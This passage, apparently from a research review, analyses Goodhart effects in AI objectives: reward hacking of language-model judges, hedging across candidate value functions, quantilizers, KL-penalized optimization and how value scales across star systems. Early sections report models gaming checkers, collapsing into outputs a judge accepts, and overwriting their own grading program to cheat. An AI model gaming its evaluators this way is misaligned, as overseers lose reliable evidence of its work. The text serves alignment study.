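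Checkers can have such flaws without anyone planting them. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that was easily swayed by stock openings. After a model was trained against this judge, 94 percent of the model's outputs were the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, 10 training runs used the same setup, and chance played a part in which 5 of them collapsed. Those runs collapsed mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted, and the model settled into these answers within about 170 steps.

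Random errors can be harmful. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, a Llama model collapsed when 30 percent of the verdicts were wrong, while a Qwen model tolerated 40 percent. The evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters.

### Does more capability help or hurt?

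Pan and colleagues expected more capable agents to exploit flawed objectives more, and newer evidence is mixed. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models had to find a logical rule behind some examples. Models trained against automatic checkers, including GPT-5, often listed the answer for each example instead, and did so more as the tasks got harder and as they used more computing time. A stricter checker removed the shortcut. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero hacked rewards much more often than the related DeepSeek-V3 on identical tasks, and links the difference to R1-Zero's extra RL training.

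In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by contrast, larger models that handle both images and text hacked less than smaller ones, although the largest, with 32 billion parameters, still did so 11.9 percent of the time under the better of two rewards. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight models learned to cheat through RL alone. After a brief earlier round of training in which 1.2 percent of the examples contained cheating, two more models cheated in 80 to 90 percent of their outputs at the peak.

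A more capable model is better at finding flaws and also better at doing the task properly. Gupta and Joshi note that a model too weak to produce the exploitable feature can't exploit it, and that models learn to cheat most easily when they rarely succeed honestly. So greater capability may reduce exploitation on tasks a model can do properly and increase it on tasks it can't, which are also the hardest for people to check.

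### Faces without noses

Katja Grace doubts that learned concepts are fragile, and she uses faces as a comparison. Someone writing down what a face is might forget to mention the nose, but an image model trained on photographs doesn't leave out noses. Yudkowsky's examples, such as a mind with every human value except boredom, resemble the writer's mistake. Grace argues that if AI systems learn their values from examples, their errors may look more like those of the image model, which produces faces that are slightly off but still plainly faces.

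Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that nobody has optimized for the most facelike image. An image model draws typical faces, and a typical face has a nose, but the image that scores highest on the model's idea of a face, among all possible images, might not have one. When researchers search for the image that an ordinary classifier rates highest as some object, they often get a pattern in which people can't see the object.

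Experiments on language models support both Grace and Soares, because they include both ordinary sampling and searching for the highest-scoring output. An ordinary sample is like Grace's typical face, and it is usually decent. Best-of-n sampling moves closer to Soares's most facelike image as n grows, and quality rises for a while before it falls. The judge that gave full marks to "Thought Process:" had also learned from examples, and it worked tolerably on the answers people normally write.

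A defender of Grace could reply that people want a good picture rather than the most facelike one, and a developer can ask a model for that without maximizing anything. The maximum may also look strange because of the request, since a human artist asked for the most facelike picture possible might draw a caricature. This reply is good as long as AI systems stay close to what resembles their training data. It is weaker for a system that must choose among new technologies or new ways of organizing society, because no collection of examples shows what a typical good choice looks like there. Competition may also reward developers who push their systems beyond typical outputs.

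### Much stronger optimizers, and the shape of value

Even best-of-60,000 sampling is very unlikely to find an output the model almost never produces. If a model gives a disastrous answer once in a trillion tries, the chance that it appears among 60,000 samples is about 6 in 100 million. Sampling would therefore probably miss the thin spikes in Cross and colleagues' proofs. RL goes further because each step starts from an already changed model, but it too can reinforce only outputs the model produces. A system that plans could search for the spikes deliberately.

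In 2022, Gao and colleagues advised caution about extending their smooth curves to models that could manipulate the reward model deliberately, because the models they tested were too weak to do so. Newer models have shown a simple form of this manipulation. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model could overwrite the program that graded it. Its early attempts failed and it went back to honest work for a time, but it later succeeded, and in the end it cheated in 99.9 percent of cases and solved 1.2 percent of the problems. The smooth curves are therefore good evidence about modest optimization of today's reward models, but weak evidence about much stronger optimization.

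The experiments reveal even less about the shape of human value, because researchers choose that shape when they choose a stand-in for it. Karwowski and colleagues define true reward as linear in their environments. Pan and colleagues' traffic objective adds up its components, so a gain in one can offset a loss in another. Reward models learn from comparisons, which show which answer people prefer but not how much risk they would take to get it, so the models' scores can't be read as shares of value. Gao and colleagues add that human raters sometimes choose answers that only appear to match their intentions, an error that experiments with a stand-in rater can't detect.

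The same drop in accuracy can cause very different losses of value, depending on the shape of the value function. In the arithmetic experiment, the "Certainly" checker lowered accuracy from 85.6 to 64.3 percent. If each correct sum has value by itself, 25 percent of the value is lost. If a result is useful only when ten sums in a row are right, and mistakes are independent, the chance of success falls from 21 percent to 1.2 percent, a loss of 94 percent.

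## When do hedging and limited optimization reduce the loss?

An AI that is unsure what people value can split its efforts among several candidate value functions, and an AI with a single flawed objective can stop short of maximizing it. Both precautions give something up, and whether they are worth it depends largely on the shape of the true value function.

### Splitting resources between candidates

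Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, imagines a robot that can move left, move right or stay put. One candidate value function gives a point for every turn the robot spends on the left square, and another does the same for the right square. If the robot has 50.1 percent credence in the first function, its best plan is to go to the left square and stay there forever. Armstrong argues that this isn't a Goodhart failure, even though a tiny difference in credence makes one candidate irrelevant. Someone who cared only about the right square, and didn't know which candidate the robot would find likelier, would still want it to pick one square and stay, because it earns nothing while it travels between them.

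The same reasoning applies to dividing resources. Suppose an AI has 60 percent credence in value function A and 40 percent in B. Each function assigns value only to its own use of resources, and the future is worth 1 if all resources go to the correct function's use. The best split between the two uses depends on how value grows with resources.

| Value grows with | Share for A | Value if A is correct | Value if B is correct | Expected value |
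|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources (linear) | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Resources to the power 0.9 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| The square root of resources | 69% | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Resources, up to a ceiling at half of them | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With linear value, each unit adds 0.6 expected value if it goes to A and 0.4 if it goes to B, so the AI should put everything in A. With square-root value, the AI should move resources to B until another unit would add as much expected value in B as in A.

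If value is linear in resources, an even split is worth 0.5 for certain, while a 60 percent chance of 1 and a 40 percent chance of 0 has an expected value of 0.6. Some people may find a 40 percent chance of a worthless future unacceptable, but anyone who prefers the even split for that reason doesn't value resources linearly.

Armstrong suggests that people fear Goodhart effects partly because they know their values have diminishing returns. We wouldn't consider a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun an even trade. In a second version of the robot example, the nth turn on a square adds only 1/(log n + 1), and the best plan returns to both squares infinitely often, whatever the credences. But the hedge can still be very small. With credences of 60 and 40 percent, the robot should spend about 7,000 of its first million turns on the less likely square. If that square is the valuable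 one, the robot gets about 1 percent of the value it could have had. Slightly diminishing returns therefore protect people very little, as the second row of the table also shows.

### What a hedge needs

A hedge protects the true value function only if that function is among the candidates and has a reasonable weight. If the true function has a weight of 5 percent and a single rival has the rest, then under square-root value it gets 0.3 percent of the resources, and the future is worth 0.05. Armstrong thinks this condition matters most and is the hardest to ensure, since learning methods tend to favor simple functions and human values are complicated. His later post *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* adds that no mixture of candidates helps if they all omit the same thing. For example, an AI whose candidates mention only economic output and human survival will give no weight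 to happiness.

The candidates also need a common scale. Suppose an AI has 60 percent credence that it should help people lead flourishing lives, and 40 percent that it should raise a number that records how well they are doing. If the number is easy to inflate, the AI might score 100 on the second goal with the resources it would need to score 1 on the first. The weighted average then strongly favors inflating the number. Armstrong proposes rescaling every function, for example so that its best achievable score is 1, but adds that each standard way of rescaling introduces small distortions.

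Hedging is easier when one outcome can satisfy several candidate value functions. In another of Armstrong's examples, the robot can reach a state worth 0.7 under one function and 0.5 under the other. At 60 percent credence in the first function, this compromise has an expected value of 0.62, compared with 0.6 for serving that function alone. It remains the best choice until credence in the first function passes 62.5 percent, even though both functions are linear. Hedging is harder when the candidates conflict. If an option is worth 1.5 under one function and −0.1 under the other, the AI will take it, even though the result has negative value if the second function is correct.

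*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a post about Armstrong's approach, objects that a mixture of slightly wrong objectives is just another slightly wrong objective. Under strong optimization, the true function is guaranteed some influence only if it has more than half of the weight. Suppose it has 40 percent, two wrong functions have 30 percent each, and a single use of resources satisfies both wrong functions. With linear value, everything goes to that use, even though the true function is the most likely candidate. Armstrong replied that this happens only if true value is roughly linear. With square-root value, the example matches the one in the table, with the true function in place of B, so the future is still worth 0.55.

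An AI could instead maximize the value it would achieve under the worst candidate. For A and B, that means an even split whatever the credences. Expected value falls from 0.6 to 0.5 if value is linear, but only from 0.72 to 0.71 if it follows the square root. Armstrong warns that with many candidates this rule can be ruinous, because the AI would give up any amount of everything else for a tiny chance of improving the worst item. Milder pessimism can help. *From Curiosity to Caution* proves that, in a simplified model, penalizing answers with uncertain rewards does better than plain best-of-n sampling.

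Uncertainty alone doesn't make an AI cautious. An AI that knows its proxy may be wrong, but considers errors in opposite directions equally likely, will still maximize the proxy because the errors cancel out. Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* supposes that the AI also knows that maximizing the proxy would be worse than following some default policy. The errors then no longer cancel, and the AI stops maximizing the proxy blindly. A commenter replied that the AI might find a different extreme plan, to which this knowledge doesn't apply.

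### Quantilizers

Limits on optimization are useful because they don't require knowing where the objective is wrong. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes as a formal version of aiming for good enough. A quantilizer starts from a baseline that gives each action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. It ranks the actions by its objective, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a share q of the baseline probability, and picks one of these at random in proportion to their baseline probabilities.

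A quantilizer makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the baseline. Expected harm is the sum of each action's harm times its probability, so it can't exceed 1/q times the baseline's expected harm. If the baseline has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-10,000 chance, even if its objective ranks the disaster highest.

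The three-answer example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* illustrates how the choice of q matters. In this example, the proxy ranks the third answer first, although that answer is rare and the worst of the three.

| q | Chance of the third answer | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.70 |
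| 0.02 or less | 100% | 0.40 |

The best q is about one half, and the quantilizer does worse than the baseline when q is below about 0.06. But designers can't find these numbers without the true values, which they don't have. In *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?*, Armstrong argues that there is no principled way to choose q. One possible world may require a q above some level and another a q below it, and the designers may not know which world they are in.

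Choosing at random works well when there are few errors and many good options. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents that receive false reward readings in some states. Suppose 1,000 states report a reward of at least 0.9 and 10 of those readings are false. An agent that picks one of these states at random gets a true reward of at least 0.89 on average, while an agent that seeks the highest reading may choose a false one.

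Taylor also proved that no strategy has a better guarantee than quantilization if an objective can overlook unlimited harm but not unlimited benefit. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) found that if an objective can overlook unlimited benefit but only limited harm, either full optimization or imitation of the baseline has a better guarantee. If it can overlook unlimited amounts of both, only imitation has any guarantee.

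Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed objectives, and they did better than full optimization on all three. In one task, a robot had to hop forward but its objective rewarded leaning forward, so the optimizer leaned until it fell over. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better there than an agent that imitated human players. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One was a pinball game, the only task where Taylor's guarantee applied in theory.

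The quantilizer's guarantee weakens when an AI makes many decisions in a row. If it quantilizes each of three decisions with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become 1,000 times as likely as under the baseline. MIRI lists repeated games among the quantilizer's weaknesses. But a quantilizer is unlikely to hand its task over to a full maximizer if doing so is very rare under the baseline. According to a Forethought newsletter discussion of risk-averse AI, nobody has settled how to train a quantilizer. The newsletter's own proposal is to give the AI diminishing returns in its objective.

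### Optimizing by the right amount

Marklund and colleagues, who showed that a safe objective for a very capable AI may need an impractical amount of information, also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. It concerns an agent that starts from the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the world or about what people value. The agent then chooses how often to follow each policy so as to maximize

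λ × (expected AI objective) − (KL divergence from the starting mix of policies).

λ sets the optimization pressure, and the solution is Cross and colleagues' formula with λ in place of k. By the theorem, however tight the limit on the information an objective may carry about true value, the agent does better than any uninformed policy for some objective within that limit and some λ above zero. The only condition is that some of the starting policies might be better than others.

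Gentle optimization works because its effect depends on the average relationship between the AI objective and true value. For small λ, the gain in true value is about λ times their covariance across the starting options, which is positive for any objective that tends to rate better options higher. In the railway example, the covariance is 0.04 at the start, and raising k from 0 to 1 increases average true value by about that much, from 0.66 to 0.70.

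The theorem doesn't give a way to find the right λ or guarantee a large gain. It also doesn't cover every objective. Even weak optimization does harm if the objective tends to rate worse options higher.

Developers of language models apply a similar limit when they penalize a model for moving away from its pretrained version, or when they stop training early. Marklund and colleagues interpret both as ways to limit how much the AI learns about its environment. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the largest possible gain in reward under such a penalty is also a covariance, which developers can estimate from the pretrained model before training it further. When the reward is only a proxy, the result falls further short of the ideal as the proxy's error grows and the penalty shrinks. Kwa and colleagues showed that the penalty can also fail when scores have heavy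 tails, though they note that a bounded score prevents this.

An AI can also stay close to a model of human behavior while doing things no person would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that a model trained to predict people can't rule out much in a situation nobody has faced before, so it gives some probability to actions that no person would take. If it gives such an action a probability of 1 percent, an AI that takes the action 1 percent of the time incurs no penalty for it.

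Cohen and colleagues prove that after an unprecedented event, an AI can pursue its objective almost perfectly for a limited total penalty for departing from its base model. The limit depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the objective and the event. If these and the other terms come to 30 bits, the total penalty is at most about 30 bits however long the AI acts, and more training data barely raises the limit. When they trained a real language model under such a penalty, it exploited its base model's tendency not to rule out simple behavior. The results were bad but not catastrophic. Any quantilizer whose baseline is a learned model of people has the same weakness. The researchers suggest using a base model that asks for help when it is uncertain, but they couldn't test this because no one can yet compute the ideal version.

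### The cost of restraint

A quantilizer limits the chance of rare good actions as strictly as the chance of rare bad ones. If the best plan has a baseline probability of one in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose it with probability at most one in 10 million, however highly its objective ranks that plan. If value is linear and the best plan makes good use of a thousand times more resources than an ordinary good plan, the quantilizer almost always loses 99.9 percent of the achievable value. If value is bounded and an ordinary good plan is worth 95 percent of the maximum, it loses about 5 percent.

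Whether to accept such a loss depends on how dangerous the alternative is. Suppose a restrained AI is certain to make good use of a tenth of the available resources. An unrestrained AI would either make good use of all of them or, with some probability, produce a worthless future.

| Shape of value | Value with a tenth of the resources | Chance of failure at which the two AIs are equally good |
|---|---|---|
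| Linear | 0.10 | 90% |
| Square root | 0.32 | 68% |
| Bounded, and already near its ceiling | 0.99 | 1% |

On the linear view, the unrestrained AI is better unless it is more than 90 percent likely to fail, but on the bounded view even a 2 percent chance of failure is too high. If failure is as bad as success is good, with a value of −1, the three thresholds fall to 45, 34 and 0.5 percent. A person with linear values who fears outcomes worse than extinction therefore has more reason for restraint than one who fears only an empty future.

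These figures are for permanent restraint. If a restrained AI leaves the other resources intact, people can correct its objective and use those resources later, and then the only loss is from the delay, even if value is linear. Waiting can also be worth a lot when it resolves uncertainty about the objective. In the example of A and B, if value is linear, it would be worth giving up as much as 40 percent of the resources to learn which function is correct. If value follows the square root, it would be worth giving up as much as 48 percent. Waiting is much less attractive if a rival with a less cautious AI could take the remaining resources in the meantime.

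## How does the scale of resources change the cost of an error?

An AI that could settle other star systems would control vastly more resources than people use today. Forethought estimates that a civilization starting from Earth could reach about 20 billion galaxies, which contain some 10^22 stars. An AI with a slightly wrong objective might repeat the same mistake at every star. The shape of the true value function determines whether this would lose almost none of the achievable value or almost all of it.

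### One mistake, three shapes

Let R be the number of stars that a civilization uses as well as possible. An AI that gets 1 percent of the possible good out of each of 10^22 stars achieves as much in total as a civilization that uses 10^20 stars perfectly, so its R is 10^20. Three value functions treat this AI very differently:

- Linear: R / 10^22
- Logarithmic: ln(1 + R) / ln(1 + 10^22)
- Bounded: R / (R + 1)

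All three give extinction a value of 0 and perfect use of every star a value of 1, except that the bounded one falls negligibly short of 1.

| Future | R | Linear | Logarithmic | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect use of every star | 10^22 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 percent of the possible good from every star | 10^20 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Perfect use of one average galaxy | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^-11 | 0.53 | 1 |
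| Perfect use of one star | 1 | 10^-22 | 0.014 | 0.5 |

The wasteful AI, which is a hundred times less efficient than possible, loses 99 percent of the value if value is linear, about 9 percent if it is logarithmic, and one part in 10^20 if it is bounded. Under the logarithmic function, each tenfold drop in R reduces value by about 4.5 percentage points.

To achieve half of the possible value, an AI would have to get half of the possible good from each star if value is linear, one part in 100 billion if value is logarithmic, and only one part in 10^22 if value is bounded. On the bounded view, any future with the equivalent of a hundred well-used stars is within 1 percent of perfect. A very wide range of futures would therefore be nearly perfect, like the plateaus of perfect outcomes that Cross and colleagues studied.

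Under the curved functions, the loss is this small only when resources are abundant. The next table shows the share of value the same wasteful AI loses when fewer stars are within reach.

| Stars within reach | Linear | Logarithmic | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98.6% | 98% |
| 100 | 99% | 85% | 49.5% |
| 1 million | 99% | 33% | 0.01% |
| 10^22 | 99% | 9% | almost 0 |

With one star, the shape hardly matters, because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. The logarithmic and bounded functions in this example start to bend at about one star, so 10^22 stars is far beyond that point. A bounded function that reached half of its ceiling only at 10^25 stars would still be nearly straight at 10^22, and the wasteful AI would lose 99 percent of the value.

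Having many stars makes up for a low yield per star, but not for a yield of zero. If an AI fills every star system with machines that make discoveries nobody experiences, and experience is essential to value, then R is 0 and all the value is lost under any of the three functions. On the bounded view, though, half of the possible value would survive if the AI left just one star to people who used it well.

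Under linear value, the share lost stays at 99 percent at every scale, but the amount lost grows with the number of stars. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes a similar point about tests of AI systems. A benchmark may report how often a model misbehaves, but each instance does more harm as models become more capable, so the expected harm can grow even while the score holds steady or improves. If the rate of misbehavior halved every year while the harm per instance tripled, the expected harm would grow by half each year, or about 58-fold in ten years.

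### Uses that nobody could test

The new technology needed to reach the stars would also allow uses of matter that did not exist when developers tested the AI's objective. Two objectives that assign the same value to every familiar use may assign different values to the new ones.

Theories of well-being illustrate the problem. The three main accounts hold that a life goes well because of good conscious experience, satisfied preferences, or a list of objective goods such as knowledge and friendship. Forethought points out that these accounts have similar practical implications today, since money, education and health help people on all of them. This agreement is not very surprising, because theories become popular by fitting people's intuitions about familiar cases, and theories that fit those cases can still differ on others. A technologically advanced society could create beings that live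 in constant bliss without any knowledge, friendship or freedom, and the theories differ sharply on how well such lives go.

Suppose that a rich human life is worth 1 per unit of resources on both the experience theory and the objective-list theory, while a bliss machine is worth 1,000 on the experience theory and 0.01 on the objective-list theory. As long as nobody can build the machine, an AI that follows the experience theory acts exactly as a believer in objective goods would wish. Once the machine becomes possible, the AI builds nothing else, and the believer in objective goods loses 99 percent of the value. If the AI instead follows the objective-list theory, it keeps creating rich human lives, and someone who cares only about experience loses 99.9 percent. In both cases the loss comes from a change in the AI's options, with no change in its objective.

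Some disagreements about new options lead to smaller losses, which grow gradually. One example comes from population ethics, the study of how to value populations of different sizes. On the total view, each life adds its well-being to the value of the world. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only to the extent that its well-being exceeds some level c. Today no one can choose how many people will live and how well off each will be, but an AI that created digital minds might choose both.

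Suppose that a life with well-being w costs 1 + w² units of resources. An AI that follows the total view gets the most well-being per unit by creating lives with w = 1. If a critical-level view is correct, the value per unit is (w − c)/(1 + w²), and the AI's choice has these results:

| Critical level c | Best level of well-being | Share of value lost by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.6% |
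| 0.5 | 1.6 | 19% |
| 1 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 3.3 | 265% |

A small disagreement about c loses very little value, because the AI's choice lies close to a smooth peak. At c = 1, the lives the AI creates add nothing. When c is above 1, each life makes the world worse, and the AI creates as many as it can. If value is linear, the share of value lost is the same for any amount of resources.

### How far do the best uses exceed the rest?

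The bliss machine does so much damage because one theory assigns it a thousand times the value of ordinary life. Forethought argues that such gaps are likely to be common. On a linear view, each large region of space adds its own value regardless of what happens elsewhere. Some arrangement of matter must then yield the most value per unit, and the ideal future repeats it as often as possible. That arrangement might be as large as a planet with a long history, or as small as a sugar-cube-sized computer running a brief experience of bliss. Forethought expects value per unit of resources to be heavy-tailed, with a few uses far better than nearly all the others. An AI with a slightly different idea of the best use might therefore achieve very little of the possible value.

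We can check that last step with a model. Suppose an AI chooses among many possible uses and puts all resources into the one it rates highest. Its ratings have a correlation of 0.9 with true value per unit. In one version, value per unit follows a bell curve whose average is five standard deviations above zero. In the other two, the logarithm of value per unit follows a bell curve, so value has a heavy tail, and the correlation applies to the logarithms. The table shows roughly what share of the best use's value the AI's choice typically achieves.

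| Number of available uses | Bell curve | Heavy tail (top 2.5% average 50 times the median) | Heavier tail (top 2.5% average 3,000 times the median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 60% | 38% |
| 1 million | 95% | 46% | 23% |
| 10^24 | 93% | 19% | 5% |

Heavy tails turn a modest disagreement into a large loss, and the loss grows as more uses become available, even if the AI's ratings stay equally accurate. But the accuracy of the ratings also matters a great deal. With a correlation of 0.99, the last row becomes 99, 85 and 74 percent. The size of the loss therefore depends on how well the AI's ratings match true value among the uses it rates highest, not just on whether most uses of resources are nearly worthless compared with the best. The model may understate the loss, since it assumes that the AI judges extreme uses as well as ordinary ones.

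Forethought gives two theoretical reasons to expect heavy tails. First, the value of a use may be a product of many factors, as in its toy model of the future. Second, someone unsure whether the tail is heavy should still expect a heavy one, because the heavy-tailed possibility dominates the average for extreme values. This second argument applies to amounts of value. If the best future instead counts as 1 in both cases, someone with 20 percent credence in the heavier tail and 80 percent in the bell curve should expect the AI in the last row of the table to capture about 76 percent of the achievable value.

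The evidence from human experience is suggestive at best. Forethought quotes Dostoevsky, who had epilepsy, as saying that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt. Taken literally, and assuming the bliss lasted five seconds, this means those seconds were about 60 million times as good as ordinary ones, but Forethought thinks the remark is probably hyperbole.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, tried to measure such differences. They paid people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to recall their most intense and second most intense experiences of pleasure and of pain. Removing likely bots left 97 people. For both pleasure and pain, the median answer was that the most intense experience was twice as intense as the second. If doublings like that continued down to the mildest experiences, seven of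 them would multiply intensity by more than 100. In simulations, a heavy-tailed distribution of experiences matched the answers better than a bell curve did.

People may exaggerate, though, and some struggled with the numbers. Of the 77 people whose answers about pain were otherwise clear, 12 gave their second most painful experience a higher score than their most painful one. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call their survey a pilot and list six considerations against their hypothesis, including the limit on how fast neurons can fire and the energy that intense feelings may require. Energy use matters especially here, because an experience that is twice as intense but takes twice the energy gives no more value per unit of resources.

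Studies that compare benefits with costs have found large differences between charity and public policy programs. Toby Ord's *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (2013) examines 108 health programs from a large compendium known as DCP2. The programs prevented between 0.02 and 300 years of lost healthy life per $1,000. The best was about 15,000 times as effective as the worst and 60 times as effective as the median. 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023) presents similar data on education, climate and social policy. In the larger datasets, the top 2.5 percent of programs were about 20 to 200 times as cost-effective as the median.

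Some of this spread comes from mistakes in the estimates. *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, reports five errors in the spreadsheet behind one of DCP2's highest-ranked programs, a treatment for intestinal worms. Correcting them raised the estimated cost of a year of healthy life about 100-fold, from $3.41 to $326.43, although GiveWell thought the true figure was somewhere in between. For insecticide-treated bednets, a later GiveWell estimate implied a benefit about 15 times lower than DCP2's. 80,000 Hours concludes that the best measurable programs in a field are probably 3 to 10 times as good as the average one, compared with 8 to 20 times in the raw data.

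This is a regressional Goodhart effect. Ord acknowledged that the true spread might be smaller, but calculated that the best program would still be 150 times as good as the worst if both figures were off by a factor of ten.

Even an accurate figure would be indirect evidence. Health programs differ in how cheaply they produce one good thing, in a world that leaves many cheap opportunities unfunded. Forethought's argument is about how much the final uses of matter and energy differ in value, and an AI's options would be nothing like a list of health programs. The data make heavy tails plausible but provide little evidence about how heavy they are, and even less about whether a nearly right objective would pick a use in the right part of the tail.

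### When some of the stars go badly

So far, most of the errors have meant too little good. An AI might also create harm, for example by running minds that suffer. Suppose that each star is either good or equally bad, with g good stars and b bad ones, and consider the bounded function

f(x) = x / (1 + |x|),

which matches the earlier bounded function for positive x and mirrors it for negative x. Forethought distinguishes two ways to apply such a function. Joint aggregation subtracts bads from goods first, so value is f(g − b). Separate aggregation applies the function to each total, so value is f(g) + f(−b).

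If one star out of 10^22 is bad, the joint method gives f(10^22 − 2), which is almost exactly 1. The separate method gives nearly 1 for the good stars and −0.5 for the bad one, a total of about 0.5, so the one bad star removes about half of the achievable value. One part in 10^22 of the world's wealth, which Forethought puts at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

| Bad stars out of 10^22 | Linear value | Joint aggregation | Separate aggregation |
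|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 percent | 0.98 | 1 | 0 |
| 49 percent | 0.02 | 1 | 0 |
| 51 percent | −0.02 | −1 | 0 |

Under linear value, wasting resources loses a lot of value, but rare harm loses little. Under separate aggregation, an AI that gets only 1 percent of the possible good from each star loses little, but one that lets a hundred stars out of 10^22 go badly leaves about 1 percent of the value. Testing could hardly rule out so rare a failure. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one star in 10^22 will go badly, developers would need about 3 × 10^22 independent trials without a failure. An AI that cared about preventing harm could look for bad stars and fix them, so the objective would have to get harm right even if it got goods only roughly right.

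Joint aggregation is the most tolerant of the three, but Forethought objects that it allows "scale tipping." Under joint aggregation, a future with millions of galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by millions of galaxies of flourishing, has a value of 0, the same as extinction. Adding a utopia around a single star raises the value to 0.5, halfway to the best possible future. It seems strange that one star among so many could make such a difference.

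As the table shows, joint aggregation makes a future in which 49 percent of the stars are full of misery as good as one with no misery. Anyone who relies on this method to show that AI errors are harmless has to accept that conclusion too. A defender can reply that an exact balance is extremely unlikely and that any view has to cross from bad to good somewhere, but the 49 percent case doesn't depend on an exact balance.

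Under separate aggregation, a future with 1 percent of the stars bad has about the same value as one with 99 percent bad, roughly 0, because the totals for good and bad are both already near their limits. Forethought adds that in a world full of misery, a view with a floor on bads could favor creating vastly more misery for the sake of a little good. With a hundred bad stars and no good ones, the value is −0.99. Adding one good star raises it by 0.5, while adding any number of bad stars lowers it by less than 0.01.

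Removing the floor avoids this result but makes harm matter even more. If bads count in full, so that value is f(g) − b, one bad star cancels the good of all the others, and ten bad stars make the future nine times as bad as the best future is good.

A bad star might also count for more than a good one. William MacAskill, in the introduction to Forethought's series, tentatively gives bads such as suffering about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods. On a linear view, a future has no net value if 20 percent of its stars are bad at a weight of 4, or if 9 percent are bad at a weight of 10. Under separate aggregation with a floor, one bad star reduces the value of the future to 0.2 at a weight of 4, or 0.09 at a weight of 10.

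### Near-misses worse than extinction

A future in which harm outweighs good would be worse than extinction. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that discussions of advanced AI should consider such outcomes as well as extinction. An AI with nearly human values might try to create happy minds and create suffering ones by mistake. An AI that wants only paperclips has no reason to create happy minds, so it can't make this mistake.

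Brian Tomasik explores this possibility in an essay on slightly misaligned AI on his website, Reducing Suffering. In one scenario, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and it creates minds with severe depression, anxiety or other illnesses. In another, an AI has a perfect copy of human values with the sign reversed, so it seeks the worst possible outcome.

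The unhappy minds have very different effects under the three shapes. Suppose each star yields a net harm equal to 1 percent of the good a perfect star would yield, and that the logarithmic function, like the bounded one, is mirrored below zero.

| Yield of every star | Linear | Logarithmic | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of the possible good | 0.01 | 0.91 | 1 |
| The same amount of harm | −0.01 | −0.91 | −1 |

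On the linear view, a future with a slightly positive yield per unit of resources and one with a slightly negative yield are both nearly worthless and about equally good. On the bounded view, they are the best and worst possible futures, because when resources are abundant, only the sign of the yield matters. An AI that creates minds whose lives are, on balance, slightly bad is therefore most dangerous on the same views where it matters least if an AI creates goods inefficiently.

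Tomasik suggests guarding against a reversed sign with memory that corrects its own errors and independent teams that each write down the objective. He also gives a real case in which a tiny error did harm by reversing a message, when a nonsensical message would have done none. In 2016 an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to call a hacker's email illegitimate but typed "legitimate," and the hackers got into the campaign chairman's account.

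If the sign of an AI's objective is reversed, describing human values more accurately makes the result worse. An AI whose values include concern for insects, for instance, would have a reason to torment them once reversed. Tomasik notes that an objective that counted only happiness and ignored suffering would be safer in this respect, because its reverse would merely eliminate happiness. In the scenario with unhappy minds, however, that objective would be among the more dangerous ones because it would create huge numbers of minds, so the safest incomplete objective depends on which mistake the AI makes.

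Tomasik also does a rough calculation for people whose main goal is to reduce suffering. Suppose the future would by default contain one millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Giving an AI a concern for suffering could then prevent at most that millionth, while reversing the sign of that concern would create all the suffering that is possible. If the chance of a reversal is greater than one in a million, the attempt does more harm than good in expectation. He calls the calculation simplistic, and its conclusion depends on a default level of suffering that nobody knows. The odds are much better for someone who mainly wants more happiness, because a future without such an AI would probably contain little of the happiness that is possible, so a reversal could destroy little.

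The same reasoning suggests that research on aligning AI with human values could at first increase the risk of a harmful near-miss. With no such research, AIs would pursue goals unrelated to human values, and with perfect research they would make no mistakes, so the risk must peak somewhere in between. Tomasik compares this to the Laffer curve, on which tax revenue is zero at tax rates of both 0 and 100 percent. The comparison doesn't show where the risk peaks or how high it gets, and it leaves out the benefits of successful research. Tomasik thinks that people who worry about near-misses would do better to study how to avoid them than to push for more or less alignment research in general.

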